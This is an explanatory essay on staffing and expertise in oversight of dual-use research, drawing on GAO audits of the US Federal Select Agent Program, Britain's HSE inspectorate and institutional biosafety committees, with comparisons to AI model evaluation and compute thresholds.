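# Building Expert Staff to Oversee Dual-Use Research, from Biosafety to AI

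## What regulatory capacity is and how to tell when it lags

Dual-use research is research whose results, materials or methods can be used for both good and harm. A study of how a virus spreads may help people design vaccines or start an outbreak, and laboratory accidents can also cause damage. Governments, funders and research institutions therefore oversee some of this work by reviewing proposals, inspecting laboratories and, in recent years, testing AI models. Their staff must understand the research well enough to judge it, even though the fields keep changing after they finish their training.

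The reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus is a well-known biological example of dual-use research. Scientists rebuilt the extinct strain to learn why it had been so deadly, which is useful for pandemic preparation, but they also showed that a laboratory can bring back a lethal pathogen. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses the reconstruction as a case study in its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), alongside the chemical synthesis of poliovirus.

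An AI model that writes and repairs software well has commercial value, but an attacker can use the same skill to break into computer systems. Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's main instrument on AI, applied the biologists' term "dual-use" to the most capable models, as Caputo recounts in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

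Biosafety and AI now overlap. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. The policy covers proposals to build such an agent even if a computer model produced the design, but it covers purely computational design only if a foreign entity of concern takes part. Definitions also vary between bodies, and WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* reports that journal publishers and editors who met in September 2025 counted this among their difficulties.

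### Biosafety levels

Laboratories that handle pathogens work at one of four biosafety levels (BSL), each with its own practices, safety equipment and building safeguards. BSL-1 and BSL-2 cover the less dangerous work. BSL-3 is for agents that can spread through the air or cause serious, possibly lethal infection. BSL-4 is for exotic agents that pose a high risk of life-threatening airborne disease and may have no treatment. Laboratories at BSL-3 or BSL-4 are called high-containment laboratories.

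These levels describe the building and the work, but they don't determine which laboratories the US federal government regulates. For that, the government keeps a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins whose possession, use and transfer require federal registration. The list had 66 entries in March 2017, according to *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. West Nile virus was not on the list, although laboratories may handle it in high containment.

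### Powers, independence and headcount

Regulatory capacity is the qualified people, money, tools and access that an oversight body needs to do its job. It is distinct from legal powers, as the US Government's July 2026 policy illustrates. The policy requires federal funding agencies to set up a single independent review body within 90 days, by 18 October 2026. The body should normally finish each review within 90 calendar days, and its members must cover thirteen named fields, from molecular biology to cybersecurity and law enforcement. The policy doesn't specify the number of reviewers or a budget. Whether the body can meet its deadlines will depend on who is appointed and how many proposals it receives.

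The same gap can open in AI law. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, compare the AI policies of seven countries and the European Union, and insist on assessing legal force separately from resources and implementation. Agencies need people who can test a system before use and monitor it afterwards, and they can draw on lawyers, auditors and subject specialists as well as engineers. The framework scores written policies, so it cannot be used to determine whether agencies have these people.

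Independence is also separate from capacity, and the two sometimes conflict. GAO noted, for instance, that inspectors from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) helped inspect CDC's own laboratories because they had expertise in human pathogens. Removing them would have made the inspections more independent but less expert.

Headcount is a misleading measure of capacity because it includes recruits who cannot yet do oversight work unsupervised. The time from a recruit's first day until he or she can do so is called qualification time. Suppose an inspectorate has 20 funded posts and 240 inspections to carry out in a year. Four posts are vacant, and four of the 16 employees are still training. The load is 12 inspections per post, 15 per employee and 20 per qualified inspector, and only the last figure is a useful guide to how careful an inspection can be.

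### GAO's five elements of effective oversight

In its 2017 review, GAO used five elements it had earlier applied to nuclear safety and to oil and gas, fields where accidents are rare but can have far-reaching effects. Before applying them to pathogen laboratories, GAO consulted agency officials, two professional societies and a panel of 18 experts, who generally agreed that the elements were suitable.

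| Element | What GAO asks for | What depends on staff |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | An overseer structurally separate from those it oversees | Little, until the overseer has to borrow their experts |
| Ability to perform reviews | Access, plus the working knowledge to review compliance | The knowledge; access is mostly a matter of law |
| Technical expertise | Enough staff who can make sound safety and security assessments | All of it |
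| Transparency | Key information for those most affected by operations | Some, since somebody has to write up incidents and lessons |
| Enforcement authority | Clear and sufficient power to require compliance | The evidence that justifies using the power |

A legislature can create a separate agency with enforcement powers in one statute, but it cannot legislate expertise, and without expertise, access and penalties accomplish little. The elements are also imprecise measures. GAO's assessment was qualitative, and no number defines "sufficient" staff, so an agency and its auditor can disagree about whether the agency meets that element.

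### Three causes of lag, and their signs

Capacity lag is the shortfall that appears when the work under oversight grows or changes faster than the staff qualified to oversee it. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) describes the pace of science, which often outruns regulatory frameworks, as a key challenge. Staff can fall behind as well as rules, for three reasons, each with its own remedy.

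There may be too few funded posts. The sign is that the backlog and the workload per qualified person keep growing while vacancies stay low. Better recruiting will not help, because the budget does not fund any more posts.

Funded posts may stay unfilled. Signs of this include a high vacancy rate, posts that stand open for a long time, and high attrition, the share of staff who leave in a year. Another sign is people working outside their speciality to cover for missing colleagues; GAO found a security specialist who had been assigned to inspect ventilation systems. A post held by a trainee also counts as unfilled until the trainee qualifies. In the imaginary inspectorate above, if one person can properly do ten inspections a year, the office needs 24 qualified inspectors and has 12. Of the missing 12, four are posts that nobody funded, four are vacancies and four are recruits in training,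 so more money for posts would address only the first four.

The hardest cause of lag to spot is outdated staff knowledge, because an office can have this problem even when every post is filled and every report is on time. Signs include inspectors who need an outsider to explain a laboratory's new equipment, reach different conclusions about the same practice, or keep checking for an old hazard when the danger is now elsewhere. Staff need a training budget and time away from casework to catch up, but busy offices tend to cut both.

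Delay is the most visible sign that capacity is lagging, but it is a poor guide to the cause. A late report may mean too few posts, unfilled posts, or a reviewer who does not understand the file. It may also mean that the inspectors found something serious. According to GAO, CDC's explanations for its late reports include severe compliance problems and scheduling as well as workload. Diagnosing the cause of a delay therefore also requires looking at vacancies and workload.

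Rules can become outdated, as can the knowledge of the officials who apply them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Executive Order 14110 set a similar threshold at 10^26. Caputo argued in early 2025 that both thresholds assumed new abilities came mainly from using more computation in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. By then, developers were also getting gains from "reasoning" models, which use more computation while answering, and a threshold based on training could miss those gains. Researchers disagreed about whether pretraining was really reaching its limits, and the Act lets the European Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds. Still, an official who had learned to rank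 models by training computation alone was using an incomplete measure, and a vacancy report would not have revealed that problem.

### Checking against rules and inventing the test

Inspectors of US select-agent laboratories use checklists based on the regulations, a standard biosafety manual and federal guidelines. They review building design, training records, security and incident plans, and a visit may last from one day to a couple of weeks. The work takes skill, but the criteria for passing are set in advance. But officials told GAO that confirming a door has a lock is much easier than confirming that people carry out a procedure safely.

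AI evaluation means testing an AI model to find out what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Often there is no checklist, so the evaluator has to decide which ability would be dangerous, design a task that would reveal it, and decide what score should cause concern. Caputo points out that models occasionally display abilities that nobody predicted from their training. Prabhakar and colleagues add that agents, AI systems that act through software tools, may change an outside system before a person has reviewed anything. When a test finds no dangerous ability, the model may lack it or the test may have failed to reveal it, and working out which is true is closer to research than to inspection.

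Biological oversight is moving some way in this direction. The US Government's 2026 policy replaces a list-based approach with a risk-based one. It defines work as having "the potential" for a dangerous outcome if people with relevant scientific expertise would expect that outcome with a non-trivial likelihood. Applying this standard requires an informed opinion about an experiment that nobody has yet done, rather than looking up an item on a list, so the policy now depends on reviewers' knowledge being current.

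AI evaluators face the same demand at a faster pace. One of two imperfect figures that Prabhakar and colleagues give for this pace is the price of running a query on a system of a given standard, which fell by a factor of more than 280 in the two years to late 2024. If the fall was steady, the price halved about every three months. The series stops in 2024 and tracks the price of an existing ability, so it shows how quickly that ability becomes affordable for many users, but not what the best new models can do.

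The other, more recent figure is the gap between the leading Chinese systems and the strongest closed US models. By mid-2026, assessments by the US government's AI testing centre and a Washington think tank put it at about three to eight months. That range is wide, and it doesn't measure how fast the strongest models are improving, because the gap could stay constant whether progress is fast or slow. But if the estimate is right, a dangerous ability found in a US company's closed model could appear in Chinese systems before an overseer's new recruit has finished a year of training.

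### What "comparable expertise" should mean

Requiring as many expert overseers as there are researchers would be unrealistic and probably pointless. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and nobody proposes having one inspector for each operator.

A more serious idea is equal skill, meaning that the overseer could do the researcher's job. This is hard to achieve because overseers are responsible for such a broad range of work. Canada's public health agency, for example, regulates work with thousands of pathogens, and no inspector can specialize in all of them. GAO reports that Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which oversees laboratories there, expects its inspectors to be experts in biosafety and the regulations, and takes unfamiliar scientific questions to outside advisory committees.

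On a third reading, regulatory capacity means only having enough skill to check another person's work. Canada comes close to this. Its regulator makes the laboratory's own scientists responsible for understanding and managing the risks of their procedures and equipment, and the inspector verifies that they have taken appropriate steps. This requires less skill because the laboratory has already looked for the hazards. The inspector can check its finished account of hazards and controls for gaps, and look for evidence that people follow it, without being able to design the experiment.

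The arrangement fails when a laboratory is honestly mistaken. In May 2015 the US Department of Defense discovered that one of its laboratories had mistakenly shipped live anthrax bacteria to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years. The federal programme that oversaw such laboratories considered them responsible for validating their own procedures. Some experts GAO consulted thought the programme had paid too little attention to whether certain procedures were safe and effective, and some thought this may have contributed to the incidents of 2014 and 2015. An inspector who confirms that staff followed the written method for killing a bacterium still does not know whether the method works. Someone has to design a test of the method, or know enough to notice that the test is missing. Revised regulations in January 2017 added requirements for validating these methods.

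Omissions are even harder to check than mistakes. The US Government's 2026 policy begins with the researcher's written statement of whether a project falls within its definitions, but WHO warns that many researchers may not recognise the dual-use potential of their work. Funding agencies must review these statements, and the new review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative ones each year, but an honest "no" contains very little for an auditor to check. AI evaluation has the same weakness. An evaluator with checking skill can confirm that a developer ran the tests it reported and interpreted the results fairly. But only someone who could have built the missing test is likely to notice a dangerous ability that the developer never thought to test for. An evaluation body therefore needs at least a few people at that level, however many competent checkers it employs.

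## The inspectors of the US Federal Select Agent Program

A US laboratory that wants to keep a select agent must register with the Federal Select Agent Program and admit its inspectors. Federal auditors have examined the programme several times since 2002 and have described a long staff shortage and an apparent recovery. In 2017 they found vacant posts, heavy travel and inspectors who struggled to keep up with new laboratory methods. In 2024 the programme issued every inspection report on time, but it is much harder to say whether its inspectors had also become better at finding danger.

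### The growth of high-containment laboratories after 2001

In the autumn of 2001 somebody sent anthrax through the US mail. Twenty-two people contracted the disease and five died. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a federal funder of research on pathogens, thought the most notable gap in the country's civilian defences was a shortage of high-containment laboratories, which scientists needed to develop vaccines and treatments. Congress and the administration paid for more research and more laboratories. In 2009 GAO estimated spending on the new biodefence research at $1 billion a year.

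The best early counts come from GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), testimony to a House subcommittee. For most of the previous 50 years, only the army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and CDC in Atlanta had BSL-4 laboratories in the US. Three more sites added them between 1990 and 2000, bringing the total to five. By 2007 the total was 15, including some still under construction or planned. Every BSL-4 laboratory was federal before 1990, but four of these 15 were academic, one belonged to a state and one was private.

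The number of BSL-3 laboratories also grew, although nobody had a full count. State public health systems had 69 of them in 2001 and 139 in 2003. The select agent programme had 1,356 BSL-3 laboratories on its register in 2007, about two-thirds of them outside the federal government. A privately funded laboratory that held no select agents might not appear on any federal list. Many owners built to the BSL-3 standard but planned to do only BSL-2 work for some time, so the number of laboratories probably grew faster than the amount of dangerous work.

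GAO asked 12 federal agencies whether they were responsible for tracking all the country's BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories, and whether they knew how many there were. All 12 answered no to both. Some of them needed the information, including the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which wanted it for forensic work. CDC and the Department of Agriculture knew about the laboratories registered with them, but nobody was responsible for assessing the combined risk of even those laboratories. Experts told GAO that every high-containment laboratory carries some risk of human error, and that new laboratories with less experience carry more.

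Two years later, GAO found no government-wide estimate of how many such laboratories the country needed. Several agencies had paid for construction in separate budget cycles, each based on its own view of its needs. GAO accepted that this was understandable in an emergency, but more than seven years had passed since the attacks. GAO recommended that the National Security Advisor name a body to take charge of the question.

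Canada had discovered a similar gap in 2003, during the outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). Officials could not tell which laboratories were working with the virus, because no law required domestic laboratories to report it. Canada now licenses work with all human pathogens that need the equivalent of BSL-2 or higher.

The missing count also matters for staffing, because an inspectorate plans its recruitment from a forecast of its workload and no US agency could supply one. High-containment laboratories take a long time to plan and build, probably long enough for the inspectorate to hire and train the people who will inspect them, but only if someone tells it about the laboratories in advance.

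### One programme in two agencies

Congress built up the program in stages. In 1996, after an individual obtained plague bacteria by mail order, Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services to regulate transfers of dangerous agents. After the attacks of 2001, it extended the rules to possession and use, and gave the Department of Agriculture matching powers.

CDC and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) run the programme together. CDC covers agents that threaten people, such as the Ebola virus, and APHIS covers those that threaten animals and plants, such as the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease. Both regulate agents that endanger people and livestock, such as the anthrax bacterium.

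CDC runs most of the programme. At the end of 2016 it oversaw 238 of the 276 registered laboratories, according to GAO, and its budget for the work was about $21 million, compared with about $5.5 million at APHIS. These figures count each registered institution as one laboratory, even if it has many, so the 276 cannot be compared with the 1,356 BSL-3 laboratories of 2007 to show a decline.

A registration lasts for up to three years. The FBI checks everyone who will have access to the agents, and inspectors visit before the programme grants or renews a registration. The programme aims to visit every laboratory at least once between renewals, and BSL-4 laboratories every year. In February 2017 it decided to make all visits between renewals unannounced. On site, the inspectors work through their checklists, examine inventory records and interview staff. One or two people can inspect a simple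 laboratory, but a large complex may need ten.

Much of the work comes after the visit. Inspectors review their notes and documents, decide which observations are departures from the regulations and how serious each one is, consult managers and lawyers where necessary, and write the report. A laboratory also needs approval before it adds a room, an agent or a line of research, and inspectors handle these requests to amend registrations. The Federal Select Agent Program approved 960 such amendments in 2024, more than four for each registered institution. An inspector who travels often therefore returns to a queue of laboratories waiting for decisions.

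### Accidents before and after inspections

A routine inspection may miss a recent accident, as one did at Texas A&M University in 2006. On 9 February, a researcher was exposed to *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a serious and easily misdiagnosed fever, while helping with an experiment. CDC inspectors made a routine visit 13 days later but, according to GAO, had no way of knowing about the exposure. The researcher did not fall ill until more than six weeks after the exposure, and her doctor first thought she had flu. A state laboratory confirmed the infection on 16 April.

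She was an experienced scientist who normally worked with tuberculosis, which usually infects people through the lungs. *Brucella* can also enter through the eyes, and she was wearing loose-fitting glasses. She was neither trained nor authorised to work with the bacterium, so checking the authorised workers' training records would probably not have exposed the problem. The university then failed to report the infection to CDC. When GAO visited in November 2006 and asked about exposures, the officials who knew of the case did not mention it. The university's biosafety officer told GAO that he was an industrial hygienist with no training in biosafety.

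The best-known failures came in 2014 and 2015, several in the government's own laboratories. CDC investigated a potential exposure to anthrax, another to Ebola, and the shipment of a specimen that its staff had accidentally contaminated with H5N1 bird flu. In July 2014 the National Institutes of Health found decades-old vials of smallpox in the storage room of a Food and Drug Administration laboratory on its campus. In May 2015 the Department of Defense discovered that it had been shipping live anthrax for 12 years. Agency documents that GAO reviewed reported no infections from the smallpox vials or the anthrax shipments.

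CDC reviewed its half of the programme in 2015, and APHIS reviewed the other half in 2016. GAO then audited both, and its October 2017 report gives the fullest account of the inspectors' working conditions.

### The inspectors in 2017

In August 2017, CDC had 51 inspector posts, 7 of them vacant. It had secured the money for its posts and was trying to fill them. APHIS had 11 posts, up from 7 in 2015. It had struggled for years with too small a budget and had used a contingency fund to pay for additional staff.

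According to GAO, inspectors often spent 30% to 50% of their working time travelling, and sometimes more. CDC capped travel at 40%. APHIS had no cap, and its inspectors generally travelled for 50% to 75% of their time.

Inspection reports were often late. CDC missed its 30-day target for 36% of reports in 2015 and 27% in 2016, and the slowest report in 2016 took 224 business days, or more than ten months. At APHIS, the average report in 2014 took 36 days, and some took more than 100. These delays affect safety because a laboratory may wait for the written findings before correcting a fault.

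Amendments could take even longer. Laboratory staff told GAO that simple amendments took from a couple of weeks to a few months, and major ones, such as adding laboratory space, took a year or more. The programme had not routinely tracked these times. One laboratory lost a research grant because it waited more than a year for permission to do the work.

Workload also made inspectors hard to keep, although GAO gives no attrition rate. It also does not say how long new inspectors took to qualify, so CDC's 44 filled posts are only an upper limit on the number of inspectors who could work unsupervised. The true number may have been well below that.

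The shortage at APHIS also explains why a security specialist had to inspect ventilation systems. Ventilation helps keep pathogens inside the building, so inspecting it was a poor task to give someone from another speciality. APHIS hired a facilities specialist in August 2017, during the audit.

Most of the inspectors had advanced degrees, and many had doctorates in microbiology or veterinary medicine. But laboratory methods had changed since they trained, and inspectors at CDC told GAO that they needed more training to keep up with new techniques and equipment. APHIS officials asked for the same training, as well as training in decontamination and the engineering of laboratory buildings. Some APHIS inspectors said that they sometimes lacked the knowledge to carry out every part of an inspection and relied on CDC colleagues for the rest.

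Conferences and outside courses were the obvious remedy, but inspectors could rarely attend them. Travel and casework took up their time, and they had to compete with their agencies' research scientists for training money. The agencies gave priority to people who were presenting work at a conference. This made sense for researchers, but it effectively shut out inspectors, who most needed to learn about new research. They rarely had anything to present, since conference organizers seldom want papers about inspections.

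The programme also had little in-house training to compensate. CDC had one training post for its half of the programme and judged that it needed three more, but in August 2017 it was hiring for only one of them. APHIS, which ran the other half, had never had a training coordinator and generally relied on CDC's courses, which had not always covered animal inspections.

The internal reviews found that inspectors varied in skill, knowledge of the regulations and approach to visits, both between the two agencies and within each. Several laboratories complained that some inspectors had treated their own idea of good practice as a legal requirement.

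### What more inspectors could have prevented

The late reports, the slow amendments and the lost grant are all consistent with a shortage of staff. CDC named workload as one of the main reasons for its late reports, though it gave others too. Programme officials told GAO that, even with the new recruits, another crisis like those of 2014 and 2015 might leave them with too few people to keep to the annual inspection schedule.

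Doubling the number of inspectors would probably not have uncovered the smallpox vials. Inspectors visit the rooms that a laboratory has registered, so more inspectors would have meant more visits to those rooms. The vials had been forgotten in a storage room elsewhere for decades, and GAO had noted in 2007 that only CDC's Atlanta laboratories handled smallpox.

A larger staff probably would not have stopped the anthrax shipments either. The shipments went on long enough for several rounds of inspection, but the programme left laboratories to validate their own methods. The case supports better training and rules, but only weakly supports adding staff.

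Experts whom GAO consulted generally agreed that the programme had put security ahead of biosafety, because Congress had created it in response to terrorism. Inspectors spent a lot of time counting vials and comparing them with inventory records. They also checked that a "Rob" in the records matched a registered "Robert", which laboratory staff found especially pointless. Yet the recent accidents were safety failures, and the programme had received no report of a theft since reporting became compulsory in 2003.

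APHIS officials replied that the programme had a mandate to focus on security and could lose sight of its original goals if it moved too far from that focus. Their concern is reasonable, because in 2008 the FBI alleged that a scientist at the army's own institute had carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks alone. If so, an insider with access to a high-containment laboratory killed five people, and 14 years without a reported theft is weak evidence that the danger has gone away. But the experts also made an argument that holds even if security should come first. They said that counting vials does little to stop such a person, because a thief can take a small amount of material, grow more elsewhere and leave the number of vials unchanged.

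If inspectors spend a large part of a visit on checks that reduce risk very little, the programme could gain capacity by dropping those checks, without filling its vacancies. GAO recommended that the programme identify the most dangerous laboratory activities and focus its inspections on them. CDC's own review had suggested something similar in 2015, but the programme said it lacked the tools to analyse its inspection data.

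Inspectors' expertise may also affect what they choose to inspect. Counting vials takes less knowledge of biology than judging whether a procedure is safe, so inspectors who are short of time or training have a reason to prefer counting. GAO does not make this argument, and its evidence doesn't show whether it is correct.

Most of the laboratory representatives GAO interviewed said that inspectors had the knowledge they needed and that their reports were thorough and generally fair. This deserves only moderate weight, because the 18 laboratories were not chosen to be representative and people under inspection cannot easily tell what an inspector has missed. Still, it counts against explaining the accidents simply by incompetent inspectors.

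Some of the failures involved a lack of independence. GAO found that the programme had referred various laboratories to the health department's inspector general after they failed to kill agents properly, but had not referred the department's own laboratories for two such incidents in 2014. Extra inspectors would not have corrected that, but the staff shortage did weaken independence in one respect. CDC and APHIS had agreed in 2012 that APHIS would lead inspections of CDC's laboratories, yet APHIS inspectors who relied on CDC for expertise had to rely on it for those inspections too.

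### New posts, joint courses and a shared database

CDC had drawn up a workforce plan in 2016 and found funding for it, and APHIS had a five-year business plan. But the two agencies had planned separately, and CDC's training strategy did not specifically address APHIS's needs. GAO therefore recommended a joint workforce plan, one of 11 recommendations in its report. Both departments accepted all of them.

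GAO later recorded the programme's response. The two halves assessed their training needs together in December 2017, and by October 2019 APHIS had also carried out a joint assessment of the inspection workforce. In September 2020 the two halves set up 12 joint courses for new inspectors and 6 for experienced ones. The courses for experienced inspectors are the more unusual step, because they extend training beyond recruits to staff whose knowledge may be outdated.

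From 2019, managers could also use a new database, eFSAP, to see where the programme needed staff and move people there. They could do this because laboratories file applications and report incidents in the same system that inspectors use to schedule visits and release their findings. By September 2020 the programme was also giving each institution one score for its size and the agents it held and another for its past compliance, and using both to decide which inspections to do first.

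GAO marked all 11 recommendations as implemented, based on the programme's documents and its officials' accounts. This does not mean that anyone had tested the inspectors and found that they knew more. The scores also rank whole institutions, although GAO had asked the programme to identify the riskiest activities inside them.

The Federal Select Agent Program's most impressive result is how quickly it reports on its inspections. In 2024 it issued 197 final reports, all within its target of 30 business days, and took 16 business days on average. It also issued ten urgent findings about serious violations, each within the ten business days allowed.

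### What the punctual reports prove

If the whole package of reforms had produced these results, the improvement should have followed the reforms. The dates do not fit very well.

| Year | Late inspection reports | Staff and training |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 36% at CDC | APHIS has 7 inspector posts |
| 2016 | 27% at CDC | CDC adopts a workforce plan and starts analysing delays |
| 2017 | 5% or less at CDC | 7 of CDC's 51 inspector posts are vacant in August; APHIS has 11 posts |
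| 2019 | 5% or less at both agencies | Managers start using eFSAP to move staff |
| 2020 | 5% or less at both agencies | Joint courses for inspectors are ready in September |
| 2024 | None at either agency | |

CDC first issued at least 95% of its reports on time in 2017, three years before the joint courses. In the same year, GAO found that one in seven of CDC's inspector posts was vacant. The courses cannot have caused the original improvement, though they may have helped to maintain standards later.

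A more likely cause is that CDC began to analyse how long each report took and why some were late, as its 2015 review had recommended. CDC was also hiring at the time, and the figures do not show how much of the improvement came from the recruits and how much from managers watching the deadline. The evidence that staffing helped is stronger at APHIS, where punctuality passed 95% in 2019, after the agency had increased its inspector posts by more than half.

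Meanwhile, the number of registered institutions was falling. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, there were 291 in 2015, 276 at the end of 2016 and 230 at the end of 2024, a drop of one sixth from the end of 2016. Most of the decline was among institutions registered with CDC. If CDC still had 51 inspector posts in 2024, it had fewer than four registered institutions per post, compared with nearly five at the end of 2016.

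This decline was too slow to explain a jump in punctuality from 73% to at least 95% in a single year, but it could help explain why the improvement lasted. However, the number of institutions is only a rough measure of workload. Officials told GAO in 2017 that the laboratories, regulations and inspections were becoming more complex, so overseeing 230 institutions may have taken more work in 2024 than it would have ten years earlier.

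The target also leaves out much of what the laboratories complained about. It covers inspection reports, but the laboratory that lost its grant was waiting for an amendment. The programme's annual report for 2024 gives the number of amendments approved, but not how long they took. It does show that twelve applications submitted by new applicants in earlier years were still pending in 2024, two of them since 2019. By the end of the year, the programme had approved six, applicants had withdrawn two, and four were still under review. Applicants can cause delays themselves, for example by being slow to meet the requirements, so these cases do not prove a shortage of staff. But an office can meet one deadline every time and still have long waits elsewhere. Under pressure, it may even meet its published deadline by taking time from work that it doesn't measure.

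Most importantly, whether inspectors file reports on time doesn't show what they miss. An inspector who overlooks a dangerous procedure has less to write and can finish the report quickly.

The programme's other results appear good. It reports that no worker in a regulated laboratory has died from a select agent since 2003. In 2024, laboratories reported nine losses, no thefts and 273 releases, meaning incidents in which an agent escaped its primary barrier or exposed a worker. Nobody fell ill as a result. The programme suspended or revoked no registrations and referred one institution for investigation. It concluded from the small number of problems that most institutions comply with the rules.

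That conclusion may be true, but the evidence for it is partly circular. Inspectors would find few problems whether the laboratories were safe or the inspectors were looking in the wrong places. To tell the two apart, the programme would need a separate check on its inspectors. It could send a sample of laboratories a second team that has not seen the first team's findings. It could also review each accident to see whether the last inspection should have caught the cause.

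The release figures also suggest a limit to what inspectors can do, however many there are. Of the 273 reports, 190 came from unregistered laboratories, which the programme does not routinely inspect. Of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment after a release, 876 worked in such laboratories. Hospital and diagnostic laboratories can unexpectedly find a select agent in a patient's sample, sometimes after staff have handled the sample on an open bench. Better staffing of the programme would protect workers in unregistered laboratories only indirectly, through guidance and training.

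### Great Britain's inspectorate

Great Britain's laboratory inspectors work for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), an independent government agency that is responsible for workplace safety in general and owns none of the laboratories it inspects. After a smallpox outbreak in 1978, it took on laboratories that handle pathogens. HSE officials told GAO that independence lets the agency define its own budget and staffing needs. That might matter because US inspectors have had trouble getting training money from agencies that also have their own scientists to support.

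HSE also concentrates on safety. Its inspectors examine a sample of a laboratory's safety measures and assess whether the laboratory could limit the damage if something went wrong. They do not count vials at every visit. A separate body, the National Counter Terrorism Security Office, uses specially trained police advisers to oversee the security of the most dangerous pathogens. HSE helps to train these advisers and sometimes inspects laboratories with them. This arrangement lets an inspector with a background in biology spend the whole visit on biology.

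In July 2017 Great Britain had 434 registered high-containment laboratories, and HSE said it lacked the resources to visit them all. It inspected every laboratory at the equivalent of BSL-4 at least once a year and chose which others to visit based on the pathogens they held, how they used them and what harm an accident might do. The US programme, by contrast, had promised to visit every registered laboratory regardless of its record, which helps explain why its inspectors travelled so much.

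The US arrangement has some advantages. CDC's inspectors can ask the agency's scientists about an unfamiliar technique, although the programme has tried to limit this to avoid conflicts of interest. Officials also said their position inside CDC's emergency preparedness office helped them respond quickly to the anthrax shipments in 2015. HSE gets scientific help from its outside advisory committees, which keeps the advice separate from the laboratories' owner but may be slower in an emergency.

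GAO's account doesn't show which system catches more problems. GAO relied largely on what officials and laboratory staff told it about HSE, and it gives no British figures for vacancies, late reports or accidents per laboratory. British oversight has had serious failures too. In 2007, when a different department, not HSE, was responsible for animal pathogens, a laboratory accidentally released the foot-and-mouth virus into the environment.

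Britain responded by merging the inspection of human and animal pathogens under HSE in 2008, and moved the licensing of animal pathogens to HSE in 2015. Laboratories told GAO that dealing with a single agency made the system easier to use. In the United States, the division between CDC and APHIS is set by law, so the programme cannot remove it by reorganising. The two agencies, which have separate budgets and managers, have to keep agreeing on joint courses, joint inspections and shared staff.

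## Biosafety officers and review committees inside research institutions

Federal inspectors visit only laboratories that hold select agents, and long periods can pass between visits. Universities, hospitals and companies do most of the day-to-day review of biological research in the United States themselves. They rely on a biosafety officer, who assesses and manages biological risks, and an institutional biosafety committee, which decides whether certain experiments may go ahead. David Gillum, who had worked in the field for 28 years, put the number of US biosafety professionals at only a few thousand in his essay *The Making of a Biosafety Officer* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023). The profession has no standard degree or career path, and since 2024 the government has repeatedly changed the rules its members apply.

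### How an experiment gets approved

The main rules are guidelines that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, first issued in 1976. They cover recombinant and synthetic DNA and RNA, meaning genetic material that scientists have joined together or built in a laboratory. An institution that takes NIH money for this work must follow the guidelines in all such work it does, whoever pays for it.

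Suppose a university virologist wants to add a gene to a virus that causes disease in people, and then infect mice with the modified virus. She first looks up the original virus's risk group, which ranks its danger to human health from 1 to 4. She considers whether the new gene could make the virus more dangerous and proposes a biosafety level. Then she fills out a registration form describing the experiment, the rooms and her staff's training.

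The biosafety officer typically reads the form before the committee does, asks about missing information, and may visit the laboratory. The NIH guidelines require an officer only if the institution works at BSL-3 or BSL-4, or grows modified organisms in volumes above ten litres. At a small institution the officer may be a researcher, or a general safety employee with other duties.

The committee has at least five members, who together must be able to judge the science and its risks. At least two must have no tie to the institution apart from the committee and must represent the surrounding community. Members independently assess the biosafety level, facilities, procedures and training, and can ask for changes. A member who works on the project may answer questions about it but not help approve it.

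The virologist has to wait for the committee's approval, but the guidelines treat other experiments more strictly or more leniently:

| Experiment | What must happen before it starts |
|---|---|
| Giving a microbe resistance to a drug, where it would not acquire this naturally and treatment could suffer | The committee and the NIH director approve |
| Cloning genes for extremely potent toxins | The committee and NIH approve |
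| Modifying microbes that cause human disease, or putting modified genes into patients | The committee approves |
| Low-risk work that is not exempt | The scientist registers it and may start at once, while the committee reviews it |
| Exempt work | Nothing |

Once the experiment is running, the virologist must tell the committee about significant changes, and the committee reviews the project periodically. The officer inspects the laboratory. The institution must report significant accidents to NIH within 30 days, and some exposures immediately.

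These rules depend on whether scientists have altered genetic material, which is an odd way to sort dangerous work from safe work. Gillum points out that an experiment with an unmodified coronavirus or bird flu virus would not need the committee's review. The committee also relies on what the scientist writes on the form. When Gillum managed a review committee, a researcher left part of a plague project off the forms, and the omission was discovered only because of questions at the review.

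### Learning on the job

In a 2018 survey of members of ABSA International, the American professional association for biosafety, nearly half had degrees in microbiology. Others had studied chemistry, engineering, architecture or veterinary science. Their education ranged from high school to doctorates, according to Gillum. He entered the field as a graduate student, through a side job collecting other universities' safety manuals and checklists. A 1979 NIH handbook explained how institutions should select a biosafety officer but put little emphasis on training one, and Gillum thinks this is why officers still learn most of the job by doing it.

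Gillum argues that most of what officers know is "tacit knowledge", the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people learn through experience and find hard to pass on in writing. Gillum was the safety officer at the University of New Hampshire when the select agent rules arrived in 2002. The university had to declare its select agents, but nobody had a list of them. He had to persuade researchers to search their freezers, which held the bacteria that cause anthrax, plague and tularemia, as well as ricin and other toxins.

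Gillum also learned how the steam pipes ran to the autoclave, the machine that sterilises laboratory waste, so when a pipe burst he knew which valve to close. During a week-long power cut, he phoned grocery stores for dry ice to keep the anthrax and plague samples frozen. In 2009, after a local woman caught anthrax from drums made with untreated animal hides, worried residents wanted to hand in their own drums. Gillum's team had 48 hours to fence off part of a car park where people could leave them.

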